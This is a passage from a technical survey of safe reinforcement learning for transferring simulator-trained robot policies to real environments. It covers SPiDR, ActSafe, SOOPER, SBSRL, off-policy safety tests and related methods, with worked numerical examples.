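The main theorem states that a policy whose average penalised cost is within d must also have a real cost within d. This follows because the largest distance is at least as big as the distance for any particular simulator. The real environment does not have to be one of the simulators, because the penalty covers its distance from them. The theorem requires L and the distances to be finite, and it assumes that some policy can meet the penalised budget.

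That last assumption can easily fail. In the two-action example, with γ = 0.99, the full penalty adds 99 to the cost of each action, but the budget is only 50.5, so neither action is allowed. The tighter multiplier γL, which is also valid under the lemma, would add only 0.99, so only the safe action would be allowed.

### The algorithm

Nobody knows L or the distance to the real environment, so SPiDR replaces the whole penalty with λv(s, a). To calculate v, it simulates the same step in n simulators, each with its own random parameters, and adds up the variances of the coordinates of the next state:

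v(s, a) = Var(coordinate 1) + Var(coordinate 2) + …

Training then works as follows:

1. Draw parameters for N simulators in which the policy will act. For each of these, draw parameters for n comparison simulators.
2. In each of the N simulators, let the policy choose an action a in the current state s.
3. Simulate the step and note the next state, the reward and the cost.
4. Simulate the same step, from the same s and a, in the n comparison simulators.
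5. Calculate v(s, a) from their n next states.
6. Store the step with the cost c + λv instead of c.
7. Continue from the next state found in step 3, and repeat from step 2.
8. Use the stored steps to train the policy with any algorithm for CMDPs.

SPiDR differs from ordinary domain randomization only in the comparison steps and the added penalty. The comparison simulators restart from the policy's current state at every step, so v measures one-step disagreement, as the lemma requires. With n = 1, the variance is always zero, so SPiDR becomes ordinary domain randomization.

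Step 8 leaves the choice of algorithm open. As and colleagues mostly use either a Lagrange multiplier or CRPO, which trains the policy to increase reward while the estimated cost is within budget and to reduce cost otherwise.

### What the variance measures

For the two-route robot, let the next state be 1 after a fall and 0 otherwise. If the average probability of a fall is 0.07, the variance of the sampled next states is 0.07 × 0.93 ≈ 0.065. Adding this variance with a weight of λ = 0.5 raises the short route's cost from 0.07 to 0.103. The table assumes many comparison simulators.

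| Fall probabilities in the simulators | λ | Share of short crossings, q | Expected reward | Real cost (budget 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.12 | 0 | 0.714 | 8.86 | 0.071 |
| 0.02 to 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.558 | 8.23 | 0.056 |
| 0.02 to 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.488 | 7.95 | 0.049 |
| 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.845 | 9.38 | 0.084 |

With λ = 0.5 and the wider range, the policy is safe and earns almost as much as the best safe policy. But little of the penalty comes from disagreement between the simulators, which accounts for less than 0.001 of the variance of 0.065. The rest is chance, since even identical simulators would produce a fall in some samples and not in others. If every simulator had the correct probability of 0.10, λ = 0.5 would still add 0.045 to the cost. The robot would take the short route only 34% of the time and earn 7.4 instead of 8.

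A developer could remove most of this noise by running each comparison simulator many times and comparing the averages. The variance would then be about 0.0008, and λ would have to be at least 36 to keep the robot within budget. The problem does not arise if the simulators contain no randomness, because any variance must then come from their different parameters.

The last row of the table shows a more serious weakness. When the simulators cover only probabilities from 0.02 to 0.06, the same λ gives a real cost of 0.084. A λ of about 1.6 would be enough, but the engineers cannot learn this from the simulators.

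Variance also grows with the square of the disagreement between simulators. If two simulators disagree by 10 centimetres in one place and 1 centimetre in another, the variance in the first place is 100 times that in the second, though the disagreement is only 10 times as large. A λ that suits the large disagreement therefore makes the penalty for the small one too small.

### The theorem about the variance

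In an appendix, As and colleagues prove a link between v and the real error. With probability at least 1 − α,

largest W(p_ξ, p*) ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n.

The theorem makes three assumptions. The real dynamics and each simulator must have a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ε from the average of all the simulators. The distance between any two states must be bounded. The sampled next states must always have some spread, with an average distance of at least c₃ from their mean.

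Sampling more simulators does not shrink the term C₂ε. Since the spread never falls below c₃, a large enough λ can cover this term too, but it also adds a large penalty to the cost of every step. Suppose c₃ is 1 millimetre, γ = 0.99 and the future cost changes by at most 5 per metre. C₁ is 2/c₃, so with the paper's multiplier the first term alone adds at least 0.99 to the cost of every step, even where all the simulators nearly agree. If a step can cost at most 1, this leaves almost no room for any policy to meet the safety limit.

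The terms with n are no more useful in practice. They depend on the number of states, and even with three states, eight simulators and 95% confidence, they add up to more than four times the largest possible distance. The first assumption also fails for ordinary deterministic simulators, because each predicts a single point, and the divergence of a point from a continuous distribution is infinite.

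The main theorem therefore holds for a penalty that nobody can calculate, and the theorem about v does not justify the values of λ and n in the experiments. The researchers' conference poster reasonably describes ensemble disagreement as "a good heuristic". Tangri and Calliess add that the guarantee applies to the training procedure and its assumed set of simulators, not to the policy that a developer deploys.

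### Choosing λ

To choose λ, As and colleagues first record the typical size of v in simulation. They then pick a range of λ values that makes the penalty about as large as the maximum cost of a step. Finally, they test policies on the real robot, starting with the largest λ and lowering it until the real cost is close to the budget.

For the two-route robot, this means starting at about λ = 15. The robot then takes the short route in only 5% of episodes and falls about once in 200 episodes. The engineers can lower λ to just above 0.46 before the real cost exceeds 0.05, but they have to find this point by counting real falls.

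Only the first and most cautious policy is strictly zero-shot, because later policies depend on real measurements. The first policy's safety depends on the engineers' judgement of how large λ should be. Adjusting λ uses up the safety margin that the penalty provided, as with CAP's adaptive weight.

A λ that suits one task is a poor guide to the right value for another, because v depends on the units and the dynamics. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, λ = 0.6 kept the policy within budget for every range of motor strength tested, but lowered the reward somewhat. On the real race car, As and colleagues used values from 45 to 65.

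### Two real robots

The car had to drive to a goal without hitting obstacles. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so faster crashes had a higher cost. Each step outside the permitted area added a cost of 1. The training simulator ignored the forces between the tyres and the ground.

Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it in five trials on the real car. SPiDR's policies, with a suitable λ, stayed within it. They also earned more reward, because they drove more slowly and did not overshoot the goal.

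A simpler remedy would be to tighten the budget during training. For the two-route robot, this works as well as the penalty, since a budget of 0.035 with the average of 0.07 gives the ideal q of 0.5. On the race car, As and colleagues tried training budgets of 7.5 and 0. Both lowered the real cost, but not enough, and the training algorithm did not find a policy that met the budget of 0 even in simulation. A tighter budget also treats all manoeuvres the same, whether the simulators predict them well or badly.

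The other robot was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged machine that followed commands to walk and turn. Each step incurred a safety cost of 1 if any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range, because extreme positions can make the legs hit each other. In ten trials per policy, as on the car, domain randomization satisfied the constraint in simulation but broke it on the robot, while SPiDR satisfied it in both. The two methods lost about the same amount of reward in the move to the real robot, so the extra safety had little effect on reward here. The safety result held when the researchers replaced the underlying training algorithm with PPO.

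On the Go1, RAMU followed the commands in only 12 ± 4.8% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. But RAMU ran with its default settings and trained in a single simulator, and As and colleagues think the lack of randomisation is the main reason it failed. Developers could combine the two methods, but the experiment did not test this. The comparison is therefore better evidence for randomising the simulator than for preferring SPiDR's penalty to RAMU's risk measure.

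### Six simulated tasks

The simulated tests are a harder check on what the penalty can detect, because they changed properties that training had kept fixed. In the cart-pole swing-up task, the training simulators differed only in motor strength, but the test also changed the pole's length. A walking robot had a longer or shorter torso in the test than in training. The race car trained without tyre forces and was then tested with them.

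SPiDR stayed within the safety budget on all six tasks, while training in a single simulator and ordinary domain randomization both failed on all six. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on the four tasks with walking robots and the pole, but only SPiDR was safe on the race car.

A map of v for the pole task suggests why disagreement about motor strength can protect against a wrong pole length. The variance was highest when the pole was nearly upright and the cart applied a large force. In those states, a small disturbance of any kind can tip the pole either way, so simulators with different motors disagree where a different pole length would also matter. This disagreement would not protect against an error that matters only where motor strength makes no difference.

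As and colleagues also compared the total penalty with the actual difference between training and test costs. The penalty was larger on all six tasks, though only barely for a walking humanoid.

They varied the number of comparison simulators from 1 to 128 on three of the tasks. With 8 or more, the policies always stayed within budget, and larger numbers had little effect on reward. With up to 32 simulators, training took only slightly longer than with ordinary domain randomization, because the simulators run in parallel.

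The method also works for a policy whose only input is camera images. The policy learned from small greyscale pictures of the cart and pole, while the penalty used the simulator's exact positions and speeds. Training took 33 minutes instead of 30. Wendl and colleagues have since used SPiDR in simulated transfer tests to train the safe policies from which their robots start exploring.

### When pessimism gets in the way

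Pessimism across simulators can hurt performance when it applies to the task itself. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) tested a planner that pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The planner tried each candidate plan in several randomised simulators and judged it by the best, average or worst result. It generally performed worst when it used the worst result. The block often stopped moving, and adding more simulators made performance worse still. The block reached the target soonest when the planner used the best result.

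This is probably because good pushes are hard to find. A plan that succeeds in one simulator and fails in the others points towards a solution, but its worst result is poor, so a pessimistic planner ranks it below a mediocre plan that achieves a little in all of them. The test measured progress on the task, with no safety budget. SPiDR avoids part of the problem by averaging the reward and being pessimistic only about the cost.

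### Inferring the real dynamics during deployment

SPiDR's policies in these experiments have no long-term memory, so they stay equally cautious however much the robot has experienced. A robot could instead use its first steps in the real environment to find out which of the randomised simulators that environment most resembles. He and Xu describe a 2021 method, rapid motor adaptation, that did this within a fraction of a second on a small four-legged robot. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) adds a safety budget and a level of caution that falls as the robot learns more.

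The method trains an encoder, a network that turns recorded steps into a short list of numbers z describing the environment. Each step contributes a normal distribution over z, and the encoder multiplies these distributions, so more data give a more certain estimate. The policy receives both z and the current state, so it can act differently on a slippery floor than on a dry one. If two environments call for different actions in the same state, a policy that sees only the state must do badly in at least one of them.

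The critics also receive z. They estimate the whole distribution of future reward and cost, not just the averages. At deployment, a risk level η between 0 and 1 sets which part of the cost distribution is averaged. With η = 0.8, for example, the robot uses the average of the worst 20% of outcomes. If that average is over budget, the robot briefly searches for a nearby action with a lower cost, then shifts its original action a fraction η of the way towards the new one. At η = 0.25, the shift is only a quarter of the way, so the action it takes may still be over budget.

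The theory compares this caution with the error in z. If the expected error after N real steps is e(N) and the cost changes by at most L_c per unit of z, the bound on the policy's cost is

d + L_c e(N).

The policy is safe if the cautious adjustment lowers its cost by at least L_c e(N). As more data arrive, e(N) shrinks and η can fall.

Suppose the two-route robot first assumes a fall probability of 0.12, the worst in its range, and takes the short route 41.7% of the time. After 480 episodes it has made about 200 short crossings and fallen about 20 times, fewer than the 24 the budget allows. It can now estimate the probability at 0.10 and raise q to 0.5. But in about one case in five, 200 crossings produce at most 16 falls and an estimate of 0.08 or less. If the robot based q on this estimate alone, it would set q to at least 0.625 and exceed the budget, so it should raise q gradually.

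Han and Feng's guarantee does not cover the start of deployment, when safety is hardest, because it ensures a safe η only after some unspecified minimum number of real steps. It also assumes that the real environment lies within the randomised range. The developer has to estimate e(N), L_c and the effect of η in simulation. For simplicity, Han and Feng use the median over the simulators, so in about half of them the error in z is larger than the value used.

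They tested the method on a navigation task and on a self-driving car that smooths out stop-and-go traffic. They simulated the deployment too, with some parameters outside the training range.

| Training method | Navigation reward | Navigation cost (budget 10) | Driving reward | Driving cost (budget 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single simulator | 91.4 | 29.6 | 284 | 31.0 |
| Domain randomization | 83.2 | 35.9 | 405 | 21.6 |
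| Adversarial training | 12.9 | 24.1 | 366 | 27.8 |
| SPiDR | 43.4 | 11.2 | 280 | 18.5 |
| Han and Feng | 49.6 | 8.9 | 365 | 16.8 |

Only the new method kept the average cost within budget on both tasks, and it earned more reward than SPiDR on each. SPiDR went slightly over budget on the navigation task, and some of its agents avoided costs by stopping altogether. The training ranges were much wider than in the original SPiDR experiments, and Han and Feng note that SPiDR's penalty can become too conservative when the ranges are wide.

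Most of the improvement came from knowing z. Without the adjustable risk level, the method had a navigation cost of 10.1 and a reward of 54.2, so the extra caution lowered the cost by 1.2 and the reward by 4.6. Adjusting the risk level takes less than 10 milliseconds per action on a desktop computer, which is fast enough for real-time control.

The method assumes that the real environment stays the same after deployment. A car that has lowered its η on dry pavement will still be driving with less caution when it reaches ice. Han and Feng suggest adding a detector for such changes.

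## Learning further in the real environment without breaking constraints

A conservative policy gives up some reward, and only real data can show where the caution was unnecessary. When the engineers of the two-route robot plan for a fall probability of 0.12, the robot earns 7.67 instead of the 8 it could safely earn. Han and Feng's method adapts to real data without retraining the policy. Other methods keep training the policy on real data and aim to keep every intermediate policy within the budget.

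Most methods for learning safely in the real environment follow the same scheme. The developer starts with a baseline policy already known to be safe and a dynamics model with bounded error. The robot may run only policies that stay within the cost budget under a pessimistic estimate, meaning in every model consistent with the data. Among these policies, the method favours those that visit uncertain states, based on an optimistic estimate of what the robot can learn there. The new data rule out some of the models, so more policies can be proved safe, and the process repeats.

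### How the safe set grows

The safe set contains the policies that the method can currently show to be safe. It tends to grow in small steps, because a test gives the most information about situations close to the tested one. In the earlier stopping-distance example, the Gaussian process starts with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres for the simulator's error. After one test at 1.0 metre per second, the standard deviation at 2.0 metres per second is still 9.9 centimetres. A second test at 1.5 metres per second lowers it to 7.4 centimetres. The robot can reach high speeds by testing gradually faster ones, and the most useful tests are near the edge of the safe set.

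A robot that always chooses the highest-reward policy known to be safe may never collect the data needed to show that a better policy is also safe. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 5 by walking, 4 by jogging clumsily and 9 by running. Walking and jogging are known to be safe, but only data from jogging can show that running is safe too. The robot will never collect that data, because walking earns more than jogging.

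As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, deal with this by splitting learning into two stages. In the first, the robot ignores the reward and runs whichever safe policy has the most model uncertainty along its path. In the second, it looks for the highest reward within the enlarged safe set. In the theoretical version, a new policy π joins the set if some policy π′ already in it satisfies

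P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

P(π′) is the highest expected cost of π′ under any plausible model, and D(π, π′) is the most that the difference between the two policies' actions could add to that cost. Suppose the budget is 1, P(π′) is 0.6 and D(π, π′) is 0.5. The sum is 1.1, which is over budget, so π stays out of the set. If more data about π′ lower P(π′) to 0.45, the sum falls to 0.95 and π joins the set, even though the robot has never run π.

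ActSafe's theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in every episode meets the budget. After enough exploration, the final policy's return is also within ε of the return of the best policy reachable in a given number of expansions. This can take a very large number of episodes, because the bound on that number grows with T⁶/ε², where T is the length of an episode. Doubling T multiplies the bound by at least 64.

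The distance D is hard to work with when states and actions are continuous, so the practical version only requires a policy's pessimistic cost to be within budget. On a simulated pendulum, this version incurred no safety cost while exploring, whereas a version without pessimism did, but it also ended up with a lower reward. On navigation tasks with camera images, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than other algorithms and earned slightly less reward than one of them. Each of these image-based runs began with 200,000 steps in which violations did not count, because a newly initialised network has no information about what is dangerous.

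### SOOPER: a baseline policy that can take over

During ActSafe's first stage, the robot may collect very little reward. SOOPER ("Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL"), by Wendl and colleagues, seeks reward and information at the same time, and can switch to a baseline policy in the middle of an episode. The baseline can come from recorded data or from a simulator, for example through SPiDR, by As and colleagues.

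SOOPER estimates the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then following the safe baseline policy. It calculates this estimate, the pessimistic cost value Q̂(s, a), in the learned model, using the uncertainty penalty λ‖σ‖ described earlier. If λ is set to the value given by the theory and the model's error bounds hold, Q̂(s, a) is at least as high as the expected cost in the real environment.

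Before each action, the robot checks whether

cost so far + γ^t Q̂(s_t, a_t) < d.

The agent takes the new policy's action if the baseline could still finish the episode within the budget afterwards. Otherwise, it takes the baseline's action. The new policy can therefore enter states that the baseline would avoid.

Suppose an episode has a cost budget of 1 and no discounting. The robot has already incurred a cost of 0.4, and the forecast cost of taking the next action and then following the baseline is 0.5. The total of 0.9 is within the budget, so the robot takes the action and incurs a cost of 0.2, which brings the cost so far to 0.6. The new policy then proposes another action with a forecast of 0.5. The total would be 1.1, which exceeds the budget, so the robot switches to the baseline.

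The robot can still switch to the baseline and keep the expected total within the budget. Although 0.6 + 0.5 exceeds the budget, the second forecast of 0.5 includes the action that the robot has just rejected. The previous forecast, also 0.5, covered the action that used 0.2 of the budget and everything the baseline would do afterwards, which leaves 0.3 for the baseline. The expected total is therefore 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. Before each action, the robot checks that the baseline could take over afterwards and stay within the budget, so it never has to look for a safe option after the budget has run out.

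The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The argument works well when each action has a predictable outcome. When outcomes are random, the forecast is only an average, and the expected cost can exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 1, and the first action of an episode costs nothing and leads with equal probability to a state where the baseline would cost 0.7 or to one where it would cost 1.1. The forecast is 0.9, so the check allows the action. If the episode reaches the worse state, the baseline takes over and the episode costs 1.1, but in the better state the check allows the new policy to use almost the entire budget. The average cost can then approach 1.05. None of the theorem's stated assumptions seems to exclude this case, so the guarantee probably needs an extra condition or a stricter limit in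 the check.

### Planning around the handover

The check protects the robot during real episodes, so the new policy can safely make mistakes in the learned model. Wendl and colleagues therefore remove the constraint from training. In their planning problem, an episode ends as soon as the check would hand control to the baseline, and the policy then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the baseline would earn from there. For example, if a plan earns 3 before the handover and the pessimistic estimate is 2, its total is 5, so a plan that earns 6 without a handover is better. The policy learns to avoid handovers when it can do better than the baseline, and ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can solve the problem without a Lagrange multiplier.

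Each step in the planning problem also earns a bonus proportional to the model's uncertainty. The bonus sends the robot to places where data would improve the policy or enlarge the safe set. It doesn't affect the check, so exploration can't override the budget.

A second theorem limits the cumulative regret, which is the total reward lost over N episodes compared with always running the best safe policy. The limit grows in proportion to Γ^(7/2) √N, where Γ measures how much the robot could still learn about the dynamics. If Γ stayed constant, the limit on the average loss per episode would be ten times lower after 10,000 episodes than after 100. The proof splits the loss into a part from imperfect planning and a part from handing over to the baseline when the best policy would have been safe. Both shrink as the model becomes more certain. ActSafe's theorem covers only the final policy, so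 it doesn't limit the reward lost during learning.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the baseline had been trained with the wrong dynamics. On all five, SOOPER stayed within budget throughout learning and earned about as much reward as any other algorithm that met the constraint, or more. It also worked with small greyscale images as input, and with a baseline trained only on two million recorded steps of a navigation task.

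The hardest test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The car received commands 60 times a second, with delays in its motors and in the cameras that tracked it. The baseline came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Averaged over five training runs, SOOPER earned roughly twice the baseline's reward after training on the track, and it met the constraint throughout learning. As with most of these methods, the practical version estimates uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble of networks, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the car.

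### SBSRL: safe in every sampled model

SOOPER's penalty has to cover the worst plausible model, and the weight that the theory requires can be enormous. Vignola and colleagues replace the penalty with a set of sampled models. Their method, SBSRL ("Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning"), works as follows:

1. Draw M complete versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process.
2. Before each episode, adjust every version to fit the current error limits. If a version predicts that the robot will stop at 1.3 metres and the limits are 0.9 and 1.1, change the prediction to 1.1.
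3. Find the policy with the highest reward in the average model, among those with a cost of at most d − Δ in each of the M versions.
4. Run this policy, add the data to the model and repeat.

If one of the versions is close to the real dynamics, a policy that is safe in all of them is also safe in reality, even if we don't know which version is close. The margin Δ covers the remaining difference between that version and reality.

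SBSRL handles exploration with a second constraint instead of a bonus, so the developer doesn't have to balance a bonus against the reward. This constraint requires the policy's path to contain a minimum amount of model uncertainty. If the policy with the highest reward already meets this minimum, the constraint has no effect. The robot can stop exploring when no safe policy can meet the minimum, because the model is then accurate for all the safe policies. On the simulated pendulum, SBSRL found a near-optimal policy faster than versions of ActSafe that used three or five episodes of pure exploration.

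### How many samples the guarantee needs

To guarantee safety, SBSRL needs enough samples that at least one is probably within a distance ζ of the real dynamics everywhere. Vignola and colleagues use the bound

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−m(½B² + φ))),

where m is the number of state variables and δ is the accepted probability that no sample is close enough. B limits how far the real dynamics depart from the prior guess. The small-ball exponent φ describes how rarely a random function from the Gaussian process, centred on zero, stays within ζ of zero everywhere. An exponent of 3 means a probability of e⁻³, or about 5%.

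With four state variables, B = 2, φ = 3 and δ = 0.05, the inner exponent is 4 × (2 + 3) = 20. The guaranteed chance that a given sample is close enough is e⁻²⁰, about two in a billion, so the formula gives a sample count of about 1.5 billion. Each additional state variable multiplies this count by about 150.

Even φ = 3 is generous, because ζ usually has to be tiny. The margin is

Δ = ζ√m T² c_max/σ_w,

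where c_max is the highest cost of a step and σ_w is the noise in the environment. For an episode of 100 steps with c_max = 1, m = 4 and σ_w = 0.1 metres, Δ is 200,000 times ζ. To tighten the budget by no more than 1, one of the samples has to match the real dynamics to within 5 micrometres everywhere. A smaller ζ raises φ, and with it the number of samples.

Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. The example of the two-route robot may show why. Suppose each sampled model draws the fall probability of the short route uniformly between 0.02 and 0.12. The robot is safe if at least one sample has a probability of 0.10 or more, since that sample alone will keep it from taking the short route more than half the time. Each sample has a 20% chance of being that high, so 14 samples include at least one in about 96% of cases. The formula is based on getting a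 sample close to reality, but safety only requires one that is at least as dangerous. If the robot has many unknowns, though, a sample may be more dangerous than reality in one place and safer in another.

SBSRL also ran on a real race car, with a neural ensemble instead of a Gaussian process. Each observation contained the car's last five state measurements, 45 numbers in all. With the same B and φ as above, the formula would require about 10⁹⁸ samples. Vignola and colleagues first trained the model on recorded drives and then let the car learn on the track. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres. SBSRL earned more reward than the initial policy and kept the cost within budget throughout. A version that enforced the constraint only on the ensemble's average estimate had higher costs during training. Each result averages three runs.

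SBSRL's final policy is also guaranteed to be close to the best only among policies that the robot can reach from the initial safe ones through a continuous series of safe policies. More samples can't remove this limit. For example, a robot may never discover that it can safely jump a gap at full speed if it would fall in at any lower speed. ActSafe's guarantee has a similar restriction.

### Choosing among policies prepared in simulation

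Learning a new policy in the real environment may take many episodes, but if the simulator has already produced a large collection of policies, the robot only has to find a good one. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) prepares such a collection by dividing the possible outcomes into cells, such as places where a hockey puck could come to rest. For each cell, it keeps the policy with the best worst-case safety score across simulators with different dynamics. On the real robot, one Gaussian process predicts each policy's reward and another its safety, starting from the simulated values. The robot tries only policies whose predicted safety, minus κ standard deviations, is above the limit. With κ = 2 and an accurate Gaussian process, each trial has at most a 2.3% chance of a violation, but the chance of at least one violation in 20 independent trials could still reach 37%.

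In one of SafeAPT's simulated tests, an asteroid lander had to hover at 100 metres without dropping below 40, and gravity was unknown. The lander hovered at about 200 metres in its first trial and moved closer to the target as it gained data. In another test, a real robot arm had to hit a puck to a target without letting it slide too close to the edge of the table. In eight runs of 15 trials each, SafeAPT had no violations and reached an average reward of 0.97 out of 1. Without the safety model learned from real trials, it averaged 4.4 violations per run, so choosing policies that had been safe across many simulators was not enough to prevent violations. The collection of policies limits what the robot can achieve, since the best policy for a task may not be in it.

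*Dynamics Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Misspecified Simulator* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces DASaR, a method that corrects the simulator's reward and cost signals. Some earlier methods trust a simulator only where its transitions match the real ones. If the simulator is poor, this region may be small and contain no safe behaviour. DASaR uses inverse dynamics, which means working out the action that leads from one state to another. This action can differ between the simulator and reality. For example, a movement may take more force in reality. DASaR uses these differences to relabel the rewards and costs of simulated steps, so that value estimates in the simulator agree better with those in the real environment. The relabelled data can still make the estimated future cost too low, so DASaR makes the estimate more conservative where it is uncertain. Xue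 and colleagues report a good balance of safety and reward across a range of differences between simulator and reality.

### Mixing a new policy with a safe one

Meta-learning prepares a robot for a family of environments so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, draw many simulated environments and keep a smaller set that represents them. They train a near-optimal policy for each environment in the set and one baseline policy that is safe in all of them. In the real environment, the robot picks the policy with the highest predicted reward as its candidate. At the start of each episode, it chooses the candidate with probability α and the baseline otherwise. The robot raises α if the measured rewards and costs match the predictions, and switches to the next candidate if they don't.

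For the two-route robot, the baseline always takes the long route and the candidate always takes the short one, so α is the same as q. Setting α = 0.05 would keep the robot within the budget even if it fell on every short crossing, so it can start at that value without knowing anything about the short route. But it would need about 4,000 episodes to make 200 short crossings. If it fell on 20 of them, the same 95% confidence limit as in the earlier example would allow it to raise α to 0.35. Raising α in several smaller steps would speed this up, because each increase makes short crossings more frequent.

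The number of real samples needed grows with the number of simulated environments required to represent the family, and with 1/ξ², where ξ is the baseline's safety margin. Halving the margin quadruples the number of samples. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Their theorem also requires the simulated environments to be very closely spaced. With γ = 0.9, costs of at most 1 per step and a margin of 1, the real transition probabilities must be within a total variation distance of 0.00065 of those in the nearest simulated environment.

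They tested the method on a 7×7 grid with an unknown amount of random movement. The baseline was the best policy for the highest possible amount of random movement. On ten new grids, all the methods stayed safe, and the new method lost about half as much reward as the best alternative. The comparison included the method from *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, which adapts a policy in a single step and is designed to satisfy the constraints throughout adaptation. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, its safety guarantee assumes that the new environment is known.

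### The error bound and the safe start

ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL all need a valid bound on the model's error before the robot starts to learn. In their theorems, this bound depends on the constant B and the kernel of the Gaussian process. Data from the safe set can expose some mistakes in these assumptions, but B also applies to places the robot has never visited. If B is too low, the safe set can grow to include dangerous policies.

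The same can happen if the model lacks an important input. If the two-route robot's model does not include wetness, every dry crossing makes the robot less cautious, so it is least cautious on the first wet day.

A higher B is safer but makes it harder to find a starting policy. SBSRL needs at least one policy that stays within the budget, with some margin, in every model that B permits. If B permits floors so slippery that the robot would fall on either route, no such policy exists and learning can't begin. An accurate simulator helps because it allows a lower B.

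SOOPER's theory makes an even stronger assumption about its baseline, that from every state the baseline's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best policy. This is hard to satisfy because the new policy's actions determine the state in which the baseline takes over. A baseline that learned to drive slowly around obstacles may never have practised recovering from a fast skid, and it could do worse there than the policy that caused the skid. The pessimistic cost forecast should be high in such a state, which would make the handover happen earlier, but only if the model is uncertain about skids or predicts them correctly.

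The three methods also assume that the environment does not change. In their theory, once the data rule out a model, it stays ruled out. If a car's tyres wear down, the model that fits the worn car may be one that the method discarded when the tyres were new. Each episode also has to end with a reset, so someone has to put the car back at the start. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both leave learning without resets to future work.

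## Testing a simulator-trained policy before deployment

The methods so far keep a policy safe if some assumption about the gap between model and reality holds, such as that an error bound is valid or a penalty weight is large enough. A developer with a finished policy has the narrower question of whether that policy will stay within the budget in a particular environment. The developer can answer this with real data however inaccurate the simulator is, but usually needs far more data than a short series of trials provides.

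### What a few clean trials prove

Suppose a robot completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were f, this would happen with probability (1 − f)^n. The highest rate that the trials leave possible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%, which is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this limit for small medical trials. They warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless just because a handful of patients had no side effects.

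| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The tests of SPiDR on real robots used only five or ten trials per policy. They measured the total cost of each trial, which gives more information than a pass or a fail.

Many unsafe policies also pass a short test. The two-route robot that always takes the short route falls in 10% of episodes, twice the budget, yet it completes five trials without a fall 59% of the time and ten trials 35% of the time. Requiring 59 trials without a fall would reject this policy almost every time, but a safe policy with q = 0.3, which falls in 3% of episodes, would pass only 17% of the time. Every trial also runs an unproven policy in the real environment.

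### Judging a new policy from an old policy's data

Importance sampling estimates how a new policy would perform without running it, using episodes recorded under an old policy. It gives more weight to episodes that the new policy would produce more often than the old one. Each episode's weight is the probability of its recorded actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. The environment's transition probabilities, p*, are the same for both policies and cancel in this ratio, so the estimate doesn't require knowing them.

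Suppose the two-route robot's baseline policy takes the short route in 20% of episodes, and the candidate policy would take it in 30%. A short crossing has a weight of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5, and a long one has a weight of 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. In 1,000 baseline episodes, the robot makes about 200 short crossings and falls about 20 times. Each fall counts 1.5 times, so the candidate's estimated cost is 30 / 1,000 = 0.03, which matches its true cost.

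Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a rule for deployment on such estimates. The user chooses a minimum return and an error rate δ, and the algorithm proposes a policy below the minimum with probability at most δ. It works as follows:

1. Put a fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. In the training set, search for the policy with the highest predicted return among those likely to pass the test.
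3. From the test set, calculate a lower confidence limit on that policy's return. Deploy the policy if the limit is above the minimum, and otherwise keep the old one.

The developers take only one policy to the third step. If they tested two and kept whichever passed, the chance of a mistake could be as high as 2δ, and searching over thousands of policies this way would make the test worthless.

*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), by the same researchers, gives the strictest confidence limit. The limit assumes nothing about how the data are distributed, but it is very cautious. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, δ = 0.05 and 100 test episodes, it subtracts at least 0.087 from the estimate, even if the data do not vary. Two alternatives, a t-test and a method that resamples the data, need fewer episodes but can exceed the chosen error rate. On a standard task in which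 a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the strict limit allowed an improvement with 900 episodes, or 400 with extra protection against overfitting. The resampling method needed as few as 50. Fewer than 0.6% of the trials on this task produced a policy wrongly declared safe, although δ allowed 5%.

"Safe" here refers to the return, as in COMBO's guarantee. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) measures safety separately from the return. Before each release, it uses importance sampling and the t-test to check that the new policy is no less safe than the current one.

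Repeated updates weaken these guarantees. Thomas and colleagues also propose a version that keeps testing and deploying new policies, and each test can add up to δ to the probability of error. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects their limit on this probability over k rounds from 2δ to kδ, which reaches 100% after 20 rounds at δ = 0.05. Another version needs less new data because it reuses old test data after a deployment, but its guarantee covers only the first new policy, since later candidates depend partly on the data used to test them.

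### Dejavu

Tangri and Calliess designed Dejavu, published in November 2026, to keep one guarantee over an unlimited series of updates. The candidates come from a simulator and the test data from the real environment:

1. Let a safe baseline policy run in the real environment and record its episodes.
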